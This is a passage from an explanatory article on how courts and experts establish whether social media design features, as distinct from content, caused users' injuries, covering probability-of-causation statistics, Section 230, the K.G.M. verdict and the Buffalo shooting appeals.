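In both columns, 300 people come to harm with ranking and 150 with a chronological feed. But in the last column these are entirely different people, so every user harmed under ranking would have been well without it. Tian and Pearl prove that, when the exposed and unexposed groups are comparable, the possible range is

$$\frac{\max(0,\;p_1-p_0)}{p_1} \;\le\; PN \;\le\; \frac{\min(p_1,\;1-p_0)}{p_1}$$

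For risks of 0.03 and 0.015, this probability is between 50% and 100%. It is exactly 50% if ranking never prevents an injury, an assumption that Tian and Pearl call monotonicity and epidemiologists call "no prevention".

But suppose that ranking protects 30 of the 10,000 users, for instance by showing them advice about recovery. If the injury rates stay the same, ranking must have caused 180 of the 300 injuries, and the probability rises to 60%. A company that presents evidence that its algorithm protected some users could therefore strengthen the case of a user it harmed. The range also means that the exposure may be the probable cause of an injury even when the relative risk is below 2. With a relative risk of 1.5, the probability could be anywhere from 33% to 100%.

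A trial alone can also mislead when people normally choose their own exposure. In an invented example from Tian and Pearl, 16 of 1,000 people given a drug in a trial die, compared with 14 of 1,000 who aren't, so the formula gives a probability of causation of only 12.5%. Outside the trial, 2 of 1,000 people who chose the drug die, compared with 28 of 1,000 who didn't. The trial implies that 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if none had taken the drug. The 28 deaths among people who avoided it account for all of those, so the drug must have killed the two users who died, and their probability of causation is 100%.

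The numbers are made up, and real estimates have sampling error, but the same reasoning applies when a platform's trial finds a small average effect. Users who sought out the feature may differ from those who received it by chance, so an expert should also ask for records of what happened to users outside the trial.

### A vulnerable person in an average population

A figure for the whole population may describe none of its members. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 users have a history of dieting.

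| | Users | Harmed, chronological feed | Harmed, ranking | Relative risk | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of dieting | 1,000 | 50 | 200 | 4 | 75% |
| No such history | 9,000 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 0% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 150 | 300 | 2 | 50% |

An injured user with a history of dieting has a strong case, which the overall figure obscures, while a user without that history may have none. Green and colleagues cite a similar example in which an overall relative risk of about 1.5 combines a fivefold risk in a tenth of the population with a 1.1-fold risk in the rest. The minimum probability that the exposure caused the injury is 80% in the first group and 9% in the second.

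*Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) shows how measured characteristics of this kind can narrow the range, and *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) develops methods for cases in which the no-prevention assumption fails. But an expert has no natural place to stop dividing people into narrower groups. If the user also has a sister with anorexia and sleeps badly, the expert could look only at users like that. Each division may change the answer, and it also leaves fewer people in the group, which makes the estimate less reliable.

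Experts can also try to rule out other causes, a method called differential etiology. In an example from Green and colleagues, genes cause half of a disease's background cases. If the plaintiff doesn't have those genes, a relative risk above 1.5 could be enough. Suppose 100 people would fall ill anyway and an exposure adds 50 cases. Ruling out the 50 genetic cases leaves 50 background cases and 50 due to the exposure, so the probability that the exposure caused the plaintiff's illness is 50%. The method works poorly for illnesses whose causes are mostly unknown, which limits its use for depression.

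An expert can also go wrong by treating vulnerability as a rival explanation. A platform might argue that a user's history of dieting made her ill, not its feed. In the table, 5% of users with that history are harmed with a chronological feed and 20% with a ranked one. For most of those harmed with the ranked feed, the history and the ranking were both necessary, so the history doesn't rule out the ranking as a cause.

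A strict threshold can produce strange results even when the probability is correct. Suppose a chronological feed would harm 150 users and the court allows no other evidence about individuals. If ranking harms 301, all of them can recover damages, including about 150 who would have been ill anyway, but if it harms 299, nobody can. British law hasn't settled whether to use such a test, which the UK Supreme Court discussed in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* without needing to decide (Laleng and Feeny, 2021, in *Law and Epidemiological Evidence*). Some American judges and scholars would instead have courts award damages in proportion to the probability of causation, so a user with a 40% probability would receive 40% of her damages.

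## Proving in court that design, not content, injured a user

The probability of causation treats everything a platform did as a single exposure. An American court usually can't do that, because Section 230 takes some of the platform's conduct out of the case. The injured user has to show that the remaining conduct harmed her. In practice, she has to blame design features, the parts of the product other than content, such as autoplay, infinite scroll and notifications.

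### Which causes a court may count

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A plaintiff can overcome this protection by showing either that the service helped create the harmful information or that her claim concerns something other than publishing.

To decide whether a service shares responsibility for content, courts ask whether it materially contributed to the content's illegality. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The site, which matched people looking for rooms, made subscribers disclose their sex and sexual orientation by choosing from fixed answers, then used those answers to limit which listings they could see. The Ninth Circuit held that the site could be liable for this alleged discrimination, but not for what subscribers typed in a box for additional comments.

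The word "contribution" can mislead people who are used to thinking about causes, because the test concerns what made the content illegal, not how much harm the service added. Suppose a recommender raises the audience of a libellous post from 1,000 people to 100,000. It has caused 99% of the exposure but contributed nothing to the post's illegality, because the post was just as libellous before. The woman's post about her ten-day fast breaks no law, so it's hard to see how any amount of amplification could meet the test.

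In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, applied similar reasoning to recommendations. Victims of Hamas attacks in Israel and their relatives argued that Facebook's algorithms had introduced Hamas's posts and supporters to people likely to sympathise. The court held that deciding which users see third-party material is part of publishing it, and that making the posts easier to find didn't mean Facebook had helped to create them. Chief Judge Robert Katzmann disagreed in part because he thought that Facebook sends a message of its own when it suggests a friend or a group.

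*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) shows the second way to overcome a Section 230 defense. Snapchat had a filter that displayed a user's speed on a photograph, and many users suspected that the app would reward them for reaching 100 miles per hour. Two boys died in a crash minutes after one of them used the filter. The Ninth Circuit let their parents sue because Snap could have met its alleged duty as a product designer without altering anything its users posted. That reasoning resembles the excess share, which also removes one cause and leaves the rest in place. But unlike autoplay, which encourages only more watching, the filter allegedly encouraged the dangerous act itself.

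In July 2024 the Supreme Court complicated matters in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a dispute over Florida and Texas laws that restricted content moderation. The Court said that a platform engages in its own expression when it selects and orders other people's posts according to its own standards. It left open whether this also applies to a feed that responds only to how users behave.

Eight weeks later, the Third Circuit used that decision against a platform in *Anderson v. TikTok*. TikTok had recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video to ten-year-old Nylah Anderson, who died attempting the challenge, in which people choke themselves until they pass out. The court reasoned that if recommendations are TikTok's own speech, Section 230 doesn't protect them, because it covers only other people's speech. The court suggested that the answer might be different if she had found the video by searching.

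Other courts have refused to go that far, including a New York appeals court in *Patterson v. Meta*, a case about a mass shooting. Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the California lawsuits over young people's use of social media, struck out allegations about the same challenge a month before *Anderson*, in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2024). She wrote that judges who would hold platforms liable for recommendations had reasoned persuasively. But she had to follow *Wozniak v. YouTube*, in which a California appeals court had just decided that Section 230 protected YouTube when it recommended scam videos. A recommendation that led to a child's death could therefore support a claim in a federal court in Philadelphia but not in a state court in Los Angeles.

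Once a judge has decided which conduct counts, the jury decides whether it was a substantial factor in causing the harm. Under California law, as the Los Angeles Superior Court explains, this means that a reasonable person would say the conduct contributed to the harm. The contribution must be more than remote or trivial, but the harm can have other causes, and there is no minimum percentage. On the imaginary service with 300 injuries, ranking was a but-for cause of 150. If the law allowed claims about ranking, each of those 150 users could pass the test, even though at least 130 of them would also have stayed well without the fasting posts.

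### Must experts separate features from content?

In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025), Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, asked Judge Kuhl to exclude all eleven of the plaintiffs' experts on general causation. The companies argued that the experts, and the studies they relied on, had failed to "disaggregate" the effects of features from the effects of third-party content. Kuhl rejected this argument for three reasons.

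First, the companies had misread Section 230. It bars claims that would make a company liable for a publishing decision, such as leaving a post up, but it doesn't bar a claim merely because the plaintiff wouldn't have been harmed without the content. A company can still be liable if its negligent design was a substantial factor in causing an injury such as addiction.

Her second reason was that an expert on general causation doesn't have to say that nothing else can cause the harm, and that other experts and the jury deal with the individual's case. Kuhl compared the jury's task to deciding how much of an employee's depression came from being wrongfully fired, when she was too depressed to go out for six months afterward but was also going through a divorce. Kuhl accepted that separating out the harm from content might not be easy, but thought it was the same kind of task.

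The comparison is imperfect, because being fired and getting divorced can each make someone depressed without the other. Infinite scroll does nothing without posts to scroll through, so much of the harm may come from the feature and the posts interacting, and no evidence can divide that harm between them. Kuhl's first reason implies that a company can be liable for all of it. But jurors would then have little harm to exclude as caused by content, only the harm the same posts would have done on a service without the features.

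Third, Kuhl held that she had to examine the scientific literature study by study and couldn't reject it based on the companies' generalisations. The companies conceded that some of the experts claimed to have identified features that caused harm independently of content. She added that many or most of the studies linked social media use to poor health regardless of what participants viewed. In her view, this tended to suggest that the harms were "content neutral" and came from features common to the platforms.

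That last inference is weak. A study that doesn't record content averages over whatever its participants saw. Suppose heavy use raises depression scores by an average of 1 point. Infinite scroll might add 1 point to everyone's score, or a fifth of users might see harmful posts that raise their scores by 5 points while the rest are unaffected. The study would report 1 point in both cases.

Kuhl did not decide whether the experts were right, because California judges exclude only clearly unreliable opinions and leave the rest to cross-examination. Two earlier decisions illustrate this standard. In *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), an appeals court reinstated testimony from experts who blamed diesel exhaust for a railway worker's lymphoma, although no study had stated that conclusion. In *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), another appeals court upheld the exclusion of an expert who relied on a single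 clinical trial to argue that a diabetes drug caused heart failure. He had admitted that the result might be due to chance, and he had ignored studies of patients that found no link.

Kuhl applied the standard to one expert, Gary Goldfield, who had reviewed five years of meta-analyses using Bradford Hill's considerations. He blamed features such as automatic scrolling, notifications and likes, and cited brain-imaging studies in which likes activated areas associated with reward. He also said nobody could completely separate the harm from the content. Kuhl held that this didn't disqualify him, as long as he had a reliable method for assessing harm from features that affected users whatever they viewed. She excluded only his opinion about what the companies knew or should have known.

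The companies also objected that Goldfield had combined different illnesses and different platforms. In lawsuits over acetaminophen (paracetamol), a federal judge in New York had excluded experts partly because they analysed autism and attention-deficit disorder together with other conditions. Kuhl distinguished that case because the social media plaintiffs allege a wide range of harms. The objection still has some scientific merit, since the five-year study of American adolescents described earlier found different patterns for depression and anxiety, which a combined analysis would hide.

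### The first test case reaches a jury

Kuhl's next major ruling concerned a young woman identified in court papers as K.G.M. All four companies asked for summary judgment, which ends a lawsuit without a trial when the parties have no real dispute about the facts. Kuhl denied the requests in November 2025 in *P.F., et al. v. Meta Platforms, Inc., et al* (2025), a Los Angeles Superior Court case.

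Meta argued that infinite scroll had merely led K.G.M. to content. Kuhl answered that a feature can be a basis for liability even if it harmed someone by driving her to keep viewing harmful content. K.G.M. had testified that Instagram's infinite scroll harmed her, that YouTube's autoplay contributed to her addiction and that TikTok's endless scrolling interfered with her sleep. ByteDance pointed out that she was unwell before she used TikTok, but Kuhl noted that a jury could find that TikTok had made her worse.

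Kuhl also rejected Meta's argument, based on *Moody*, that the First Amendment protects its way of organising posts as expression. Kuhl had already held that endless scrolling isn't comparable to a publisher's choices in making a compilation, because it affects how people use the platform whatever the posts contain.

K.G.M. can report that she kept scrolling and slept badly. Testimony like this is enough to create a dispute, but it's weak evidence of causation because she can't know how she would have felt after the same years with a feed that didn't scroll endlessly.

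Meta had also asked for separate rulings on 20 injuries, features and warnings. California procedure doesn't let a judge decide pieces of a claim this way, so the jury would judge each platform's design as a whole. So even a complete victory for K.G.M. would not establish how much harm infinite scroll did compared with notifications.

K.G.M.'s other claim, that the companies should have warned users, avoids much of this difficulty. Her mother testified that she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known of the dangers. If jurors believed her mother's testimony, a warning would have meant a childhood without the phone, which would have prevented the harm from both the posts and the features. K.G.M. could then show that the failure to warn made a difference without separating the two. It is a separate question whether Section 230 allows compensation for all of that harm.

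### The K.G.M. trial

TikTok and Snap settled before the trial began in early 2026, leaving Meta and Google as defendants. *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the key jury instruction, which said jurors couldn't hold a company liable for letting third-party content appear on its platform or for "recommending any third-party content" to K.G.M. They could count only harm from a feature or activity that was part of the platform's design or operation.

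In the earlier decomposition, ranking added 118 injuries, 72 of them because it showed fasting posts to more users. A strict reading of such an instruction would exclude those 72 and leave 46, or 39%. Making this calculation for one person's injury would be much harder.

K.G.M., who was 20, told the jury that she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and was on social media "all day long" as a child. Her lawyers argued that infinite feeds, autoplay and notifications made her addicted, and that the addiction worsened her depression, anxiety and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance.

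The companies blamed other causes for the plaintiff's problems, which MLex (2026) lists as divorce and verbal abuse in her family, conflicts with relatives, academic difficulties and social struggles. Meta also said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube argued that it was more like television than social media and that her use had declined as she got older. *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that, according to YouTube's data, she had spent an average of about one minute a day on YouTube Shorts, its endless feed of short videos.

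The figure for Shorts is good evidence that this feed did her little harm. But Shorts launched in 2020, when she was about 14, so the figure doesn't cover autoplay or the eight or so years she had already been using YouTube. The evidence about her family is similarly limited, because her home life may also have made her more vulnerable to the apps.

On 25 March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found for K.G.M. by ten votes to two. Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) contained seven questions about Meta, covering negligent design, failure to warn and whether each was a substantial factor in her harm. The jurors answered yes to all seven and gave the same answers about YouTube. They also found that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, which allowed them to award punitive damages.

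| | Meta | YouTube | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Compensation | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Punitive damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |

The 70% is Meta's share of the responsibility divided between Meta and YouTube, not the proportion of K.G.M.'s illness that Instagram or its algorithm caused. The damages form, *Verdict Form*, listed only those two companies and required their percentages to add up to 100. It had no line for the people who made the posts, K.G.M.'s family, TikTok or Snap. Jurors could therefore have divided responsibility 70/30 whether they thought the two platforms' designs had caused a tenth of her illness or nine-tenths of it.

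Jurors may have allowed for other causes when they settled on $3 million, but the form didn't require them to show how. Calvert describes a finding that third-party content wasn't what harmed K.G.M. as central to the verdict. That goes too far, because no question on the form was about content. The jury found that design contributed substantially to her harm, which could be true even if content contributed more.

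In June, Kuhl refused the companies' request to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. Despite Meta's argument about third-party content, she found substantial evidence that Meta's features had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared" (quoted in MediaPost). She made a similar finding about YouTube. A judge who upholds a verdict on this basis decides only that reasonable jurors could have reached it.

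Meta filed a notice of appeal in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and Google followed about a week later (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

### Would a feed of television static addict anyone?

Critics of these lawsuits often argue that nobody would become addicted to an endless feed of television static, so the content must cause the harm. The companies similarly wrote in their motion against Goldfield that a blank screen wouldn't keep anyone from sleeping. Kuhl called this a disguised but-for argument and rejected it.

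The imaginary trial of autoplay can test the argument with one more kind of video. The figures are again points of body dissatisfaction.

| | Autoplay off | Autoplay on | Added by autoplay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television static | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Cooking videos | 50 | 51 | 1 |
| Fasting videos | 53 | 57 | 4 |

The critics are right that the first row shows content is a necessary cause, because autoplay needs content people want to watch. But content needn't be the only cause. A user who watched fasting videos with autoplay would have scored 4 points lower without autoplay, whatever would have happened with static. The static argument also uses a baseline that doesn't match any legal decision. If a company had a duty to leave out autoplay, the relevant comparison is with the same videos without autoplay.

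A similar argument would clear the content of blame. If people had to order each fasting video and wait a week for it to arrive by post, few would watch compulsively, but that doesn't make the videos harmless.

The argument exposes an ambiguity in Kuhl's rulings. She writes of harm "regardless of the content", which most naturally means the 1 point that autoplay adds even to cooking videos. But she also writes that a company can be liable for a feature that impelled someone to keep viewing harmful content, and that covers all 4 points. A plaintiff whose illness depended on what she saw, as an eating disorder may well have, needs the second reading. The appeals could depend on which reading Section 230 permits.

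The static argument is also stronger against some features than others. A notification can wake a teenager at two in the morning whatever its content. Ranking works mostly by changing which posts she sees, so its effect is much harder to describe without mentioning content. Hollingsworth LLP lists algorithmic amplification of content among the features that K.G.M.'s lawyers attacked, even though jurors couldn't hold the companies liable for recommending content. The R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* warns of the consequences if courts let plaintiffs describe the ranking of speech as product design.

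Some of the other objections Calvert collects have less to do with causation. The legal scholar Erwin Chemerinsky observes that television series and novels also use cliffhangers to keep people watching and reading. If he's right, it may be unfair to call infinite scroll negligent, but the feature could still have harmed K.G.M. The Wall Street Journal's editorial board points out that most children who use social media don't have severe problems. We would expect that if the features mainly harm people who are already vulnerable, and K.G.M. had been exposed to domestic abuse as a young child.

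### The federal cases

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, California, oversees the related federal lawsuits, including the 2,400 addiction suits mentioned earlier. In November 2023 she examined the alleged design defects one by one, and she and Kuhl have classified some of them differently.

| Alleged defect | Gonzalez Rogers | Kuhl |
|---|---|---|
| A feed with no end | Barred | Allowed |
| Poor tools for reporting images of child abuse | Allowed | Barred |
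| Recommendations by algorithm | Barred | Barred |

The Los Angeles Superior Court explains why the judges disagreed about reporting tools. Gonzalez Rogers reasoned that a company can receive a report without having to remove anything. Kuhl agreed, but thought reporting tools are part of how a company decides what to remove, which is a publisher's decision. Neither judge disputed how the features work. An expert therefore can't settle what counts as "design" by studying the product, and an estimate prepared for one court may include features that the other excludes.

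In the federal rulings, Gonzalez Rogers has still let plaintiffs argue that companies should have warned users about the risk of addiction, even when that risk comes from features that plaintiffs can't challenge directly as defects.

Federal courts also use a different test for experts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires the party calling an expert to show that the opinion more likely than not reflects a reliable application of reliable methods. The acetaminophen experts failed this test, and judges have used it to exclude experts for leaving too large a gap between their data and their conclusions. An opinion that blames a particular feature based on studies of total screen time is more vulnerable to that objection in federal court than under California's rules.

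School districts' lawsuits require a different kind of causal evidence. The Breathitt County district in Kentucky sought compensation for disruption in its classrooms. The ABA Journal reports that its lawyers also wanted an injunction covering age verification, parental controls, constant notifications and videos that play automatically.

A district's loss is a total across many pupils, so in principle an expert could estimate it from group data without working out which pupils the apps harmed. If a district has 60 more counselling cases a year than it would with less addictive apps, and each costs $3,000, the loss is $180,000 a year. But the causal chain is longer than in a case like K.G.M.'s, because the district has to show both that the features changed pupils' behaviour and that this behaviour raised its costs. It also has to exclude the costs that other apps, the content and the pupils'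 other troubles would have caused anyway.

The largest federal case ended without a verdict. Twenty-nine states sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of deliberately designing features that addict children, hiding the dangers and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. A trial of four states' claims began in Oakland on 18 August 2026. Eight days later, the states announced a $17 billion settlement of claims by 47 states (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The settlement still needed the court's approval, according to the California Attorney General.

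The amount Meta agreed to pay is weak evidence of how much harm its features caused. Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026) reports that Meta would pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other large social media companies adopted comparable protections. The extra $5 billion therefore depends on those companies' later decisions, which can't change how many children Instagram had already harmed. Ortutay reports that the $1.4 trillion demand mentioned earlier came from a court filing in which Meta described the largest possible penalties, so it isn't an estimate of harm either. Ortutay adds that legal experts thought such an award unlikely, if not impossible.

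The terms cover both design and content. Meta agreed to a hard cap on children's daily use, no push notifications during weekday school hours, and limits on features such as "like" counts. It also agreed to controls on harmful material about eating disorders and self-harm. If Meta introduces all of these together, researchers will be able to measure only their combined effect on teenagers' health. Introducing them at different times in different states would let researchers estimate the effects separately, and could produce the evidence about individual features that the trial never reached.

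### Cases that didn't have to separate the two

A New Mexico jury found against Meta the day before the K.G.M. verdict. State investigators had gone undercover to show that child predators were using Meta's platforms. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the state alleged that Instagram's algorithms had recommended would-be abusers' accounts to children. The jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating consumer-protection law, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026). Meta said it would appeal.

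New Mexico's $375 million penalty is 125 times K.G.M.'s compensation, but it penalizes violations rather than compensating for injury. The state's consumer law allows up to $5,000 for each wilful violation, so the total corresponds to 75,000 violations at the maximum rate. Such a penalty depends on what the company did and how often, and doesn't require an estimate of how many children suffered or how ill they would have been without Instagram. A state can therefore win a large award with much weaker evidence of injury than an individual needs, and the size of the award isn't an estimate of the harm.

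In Britain, the inquest into Molly Russell's death considered the causes that the Los Angeles jurors had to leave out. Molly died in November 2017, aged 14. In her last six months, she saved, liked or shared about 16,300 Instagram posts, of which about 2,100 concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. In September 2022 the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. He found that the material had contributed to her death in a more than minimal way, and that algorithms had led to binges of images, videos and text, some of which she hadn't asked for.

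The "more than minimal" threshold is close to California's substantial-factor test. The main difference is which causes count. Section 230 doesn't apply in Britain, so Walker could consider both the posts and the software that selected them, without having to show that one would have done harm regardless of the other.

Walker's findings don't establish how much the algorithms contributed. The 2,100 posts are about 13% of those Molly engaged with, but estimating amplification would require knowing what she was shown and what she would have seen under a baseline such as a chronological feed. Walker didn't need that estimate, because an English coroner determines how someone died but can't decide civil liability or award damages.

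## Proving a link to violence committed by someone else

K.G.M. and Molly Russell used the platforms themselves. When a user attacks other people, the victims may never have opened the app, and their lawyers have to prove a longer causal chain. They must show that the platform changed what the attacker saw, that this changed what he was willing to do, and that the attack resulted from that change.

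The attacker's own decision is the hardest link to prove, because the law often treats a deliberate crime as the responsibility of the criminal alone. Such attacks are also so rare that no experiment could measure how often recommendations lead to them. And it's difficult to make the case without relying on the content. Infinite scroll could keep a teenager awake whatever she watches, but it's hard to see how it could make someone want to kill people of another race without posts that gave him the idea.

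### When a crime breaks the causal chain

Proximate cause is the legal requirement that a harm be a sufficiently direct and foreseeable result of the conduct. Courts need this limit because any harm has endless but-for causes. A gunman who drives to his victims couldn't have reached them without the car, but nobody would hold the dealer who sold it liable for their deaths.

An intervening act is something another person does between the defendant's conduct and the injury. Under New York law, it breaks the chain of causation if it is extraordinary in the circumstances, not foreseeable in the normal course of events, or far removed from what the defendant did. Crimes often fit this description, but not always. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken front-door lock despite repeated burglaries may be liable if a burglar attacks a tenant, because the lock was there to prevent such attacks.

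The defendant doesn't have to foresee exactly how the harm will happen. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), a driver had an epileptic seizure and crashed into a poorly protected roadside work site, where boiling enamel burned a worker. New York's highest court held that the contractor could be liable even if it couldn't have foreseen the seizure, because it could have foreseen that a car might enter the site. A case can therefore depend on how broadly the court describes what happened. It is easier to foresee that some user will attack somebody than that a teenager will spend months planning a massacre in a city 200 miles away.

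### The Buffalo lawsuits

On 14 May 2022, Payton Gendron, a white 18-year-old, drove more than 200 miles to a grocery store in a mainly Black neighbourhood of Buffalo, New York, where he killed ten Black people and wounded three others. He believed in the "Great Replacement", a conspiracy theory that white populations are being deliberately replaced with immigrants and people of colour.

Survivors and victims' relatives sued the companies whose platforms Gendron had used. According to the New York Appellate Division, Fourth Department's *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), they alleged that recommendation algorithms had fed him a steady stream of racist and violent posts, and that the platforms had addicted him, isolating him and helping to radicalise him. They accepted that 4chan, Discord, Twitch and Snapchat didn't use such algorithms, but argued that rewards for frequent use, such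 as badges and streaks, made those services addictive too.

Gendron's use of 4chan, an anonymous forum, complicates the claim about algorithms. The New York Attorney General's 2022 report on the shooting found that, by his own account, his path to white supremacy began when he saw a clip there of the 2019 mosque shootings in Christchurch, New Zealand. The excess share of the other platforms' recommendations is small if he would have reached the same beliefs on 4chan alone, however many racist posts they showed him, but it could be large if those recommendations turned a passing interest into an obsession. The courts did not have to decide this, because they ruled before trial and assumed the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true.

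### Why the plaintiffs lost the first appeal

A trial judge let the claims proceed in 2024, but the Fourth Department, an intermediate appeals court, dismissed them in July 2025 by three votes to two. The majority thought the plaintiffs were really suing over content, because they couldn't plausibly allege that Gendron would have murdered anyone if he had become addicted to "cooking tutorials or cat videos". It concluded that the claims treated the companies as publishers of other people's posts, which Section 230 forbids.

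The plaintiffs wanted the court to follow *Anderson*, which treated TikTok's recommendations as TikTok's own speech. The majority replied that this would make platforms liable for every defamatory post they recommend. It added that if recommendations are a platform's own speech, the First Amendment protects them under *Moody*. The majority described the position as "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose", since the companies would win either way.

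In its First Amendment argument, the majority said that the question *Moody* left open, about feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, didn't arise because the plaintiffs accused the companies of choosing posts to maximise Gendron's engagement. But engagement ranking chooses posts largely by predicting what a user will do from what he has done before, so the distinction between the two kinds of feed seems weak.

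The majority also held that if the plaintiffs relied on addiction alone, regardless of content, their claims would fail on causation because Gendron's crimes were an unforeseeable intervening act.

Together, the two holdings leave the plaintiffs almost no argument. If cat videos would never have led to murder, addictive design has no effect on murder by itself, and any effect it had came from its interaction with racist posts. That interaction could still give the design a large excess share. But Section 230 bars the claim if it relies on the posts, and the plaintiffs can't show an interaction without them.

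The two dissenters, in an opinion by Justice Nowak, thought the claims concerned design. They quoted Gendron, who wrote at two in the morning that he was "a literal addict to my phone". They listed changes that wouldn't have required the companies to remove any posts, including parental controls, fewer notifications and a way for users to limit their time on the platforms. They also compared autoplay and infinite scroll to Snapchat's speed filter in *Lemmon*.

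The comparison with the speed filter works better for the companies' duties than for causation. A company can remove either the filter or night-time notifications without changing anyone's messages. But the filter allegedly encouraged speeding directly, whereas there are many steps between a phone keeping a teenager awake and a mass shooting. Gendron's diary is good evidence that he felt addicted, but it doesn't show what he would have done if he had slept.

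### The 4–3 decision in New York's highest court

The plaintiffs then appealed to the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court. Their *Brief for Plaintiffs Appellants* (2026) argued that the platforms were addictive regardless of the content they showed, and that the addiction was a proximate cause of the shooting. It also argued that Section 230 shouldn't bar the claims even if content was part of the causal chain. The Knight Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) took a narrower view of liability, in which a platform loses its immunity only if it contributes to the content's illegality in some way beyond amplifying it.

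On 23 November 2026 the court upheld the dismissal by four votes to three. Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, describes an unsigned majority opinion of six paragraphs and fewer than 1,000 words. The majority rejected the claims against Amazon, Discord, Twitch and 4chan because the plaintiffs had never specified which of those services' features were addictive.

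For the claims against Meta, Google and Reddit, the majority relied on proximate cause instead of Section 230. It held that the plaintiffs had failed to show that the shooting was a "natural and foreseeable consequence" of how the companies designed and ran their platforms. It decided as a question of law, without leaving it to a jury, that Gendron's actions were "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain". The majority did not rule out that the platforms influenced him, and the claims would fail even if he would never have attacked anyone without them.

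Judge Caitlin Halligan, who supplied the fourth vote, wrote separately that Gendron had researched and planned the attack at length, and that she knew of no court that had held provocative content to be the proximate cause of a violent crime. One fairly close case is *Braun v. Soldier of Fortune* (1992), in which a federal appeals court upheld damages against a magazine for a murder that followed from a "gun for hire" advertisement. But that advertisement put a customer in touch with a killer rather than persuading someone to become one.

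Halligan also warned that liability would "sweep broadly" if plaintiffs could rely on a correlation between social media use and a type of harmful act by any one user. Her stated concern is how far liability would reach, which would remain a concern even if researchers proved the correlation was causal, although Goldman takes the warning as a reminder that correlation isn't causation. She also noted that the plaintiffs accepted that content was a necessary link in the causal chain. The Fourth Department had used that link to apply Section 230, but Halligan treated it as a reason to doubt that the design was a proximate cause.

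Judge Jenny Rivera wrote for the three dissenters, who thought the plaintiffs had alleged enough to continue. Peltz (2026) reports in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting* that they cited Gendron's description of himself as an "addict" whose mental health had "seriously degraded". Dunya News' *Social media companies not liable for Buffalo mass shooting* (2026) reports that Rivera wanted juries to decide whether the prevalence of mass shootings had put the companies on notice that their products could trigger one.

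The plaintiffs' lawyer said the families were considering their options. They have little prospect in the US Supreme Court, because the decision on Meta, Google and Reddit rests on state law, which that court doesn't normally review.

### What the footnote leaves open

In a footnote, the majority limited its conclusion to the case's "unusual facts", in which the features allegedly harmed the shooter and not the plaintiffs directly. A New York teenager who blames Instagram for her own depression can therefore still sue, and may have a better chance than the result suggests. Halligan agreed with the dissenters that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that the companies wrongfully designed addictive products, so four of the seven judges accepted that part of the claim. She also had "little doubt" that a plaintiff could show a connection between a platform's design and harm to young users'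 mental health.

Such a teenager would still have to deal with Section 230. The majority didn't apply it to Meta, Google or Reddit, and Halligan thought the court's precedent did little to settle whether modern platforms' activities count as traditional editing.

The line is less clear for other victims. Suppose an addicted boy hits his mother when she takes away his phone. The features harmed her only indirectly, through him, but his outburst is far easier to foresee than a massacre. A federal judge drew a similar line in a ruling on the school districts' lawsuits (reproduced by FindLaw), letting negligence claims proceed but excluding some allegations because other people's unforeseeable conduct broke the causal chain.

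### One attacker among a million users

The rarity of mass shootings affects foreseeability and but-for causation in opposite ways. Suppose a platform's algorithm recommends large amounts of extremist material to a million users. Without the recommendations, one in ten million such people would attack strangers in a given year. The recommendations multiply that risk by ten. (All of these figures are invented.)

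| Among the million users | Without recommendations | With recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| One user's chance of attacking in a year | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Expected attacks in ten years | 1 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one attack in ten years | 63% | More than 99.9% |

Even after a tenfold increase, any one user almost certainly won't attack anyone. The platform also couldn't pick out the few who will. Even software that identified every future attacker and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else would flag about 10,000 harmless users for each attacker in a given year.

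Yet if one of these users does attack, the recommendations are probably a but-for cause. With a relative risk of 10, the minimum probability of causation is 1 − 1/10, or 90%, above the 50% that a civil claim usually requires. So a court can say without contradiction that nobody could have foreseen this person's crime and that he probably wouldn't have committed it without the recommendations.

Nobody knows whether the multiplier is 10, 1.1 or 1. Detecting even a tenfold increase would take a year-long trial with more than ten million people in each group, by the sample-size formula used earlier for eating disorders, and no ethics board would allow it. Comparing attackers' viewing histories with other people's doesn't establish the multiplier, because people already drawn to violence look for violent material. The German outage study can't supply a multiplier for recommendations either, because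 it compared having Facebook with having no Facebook at all.

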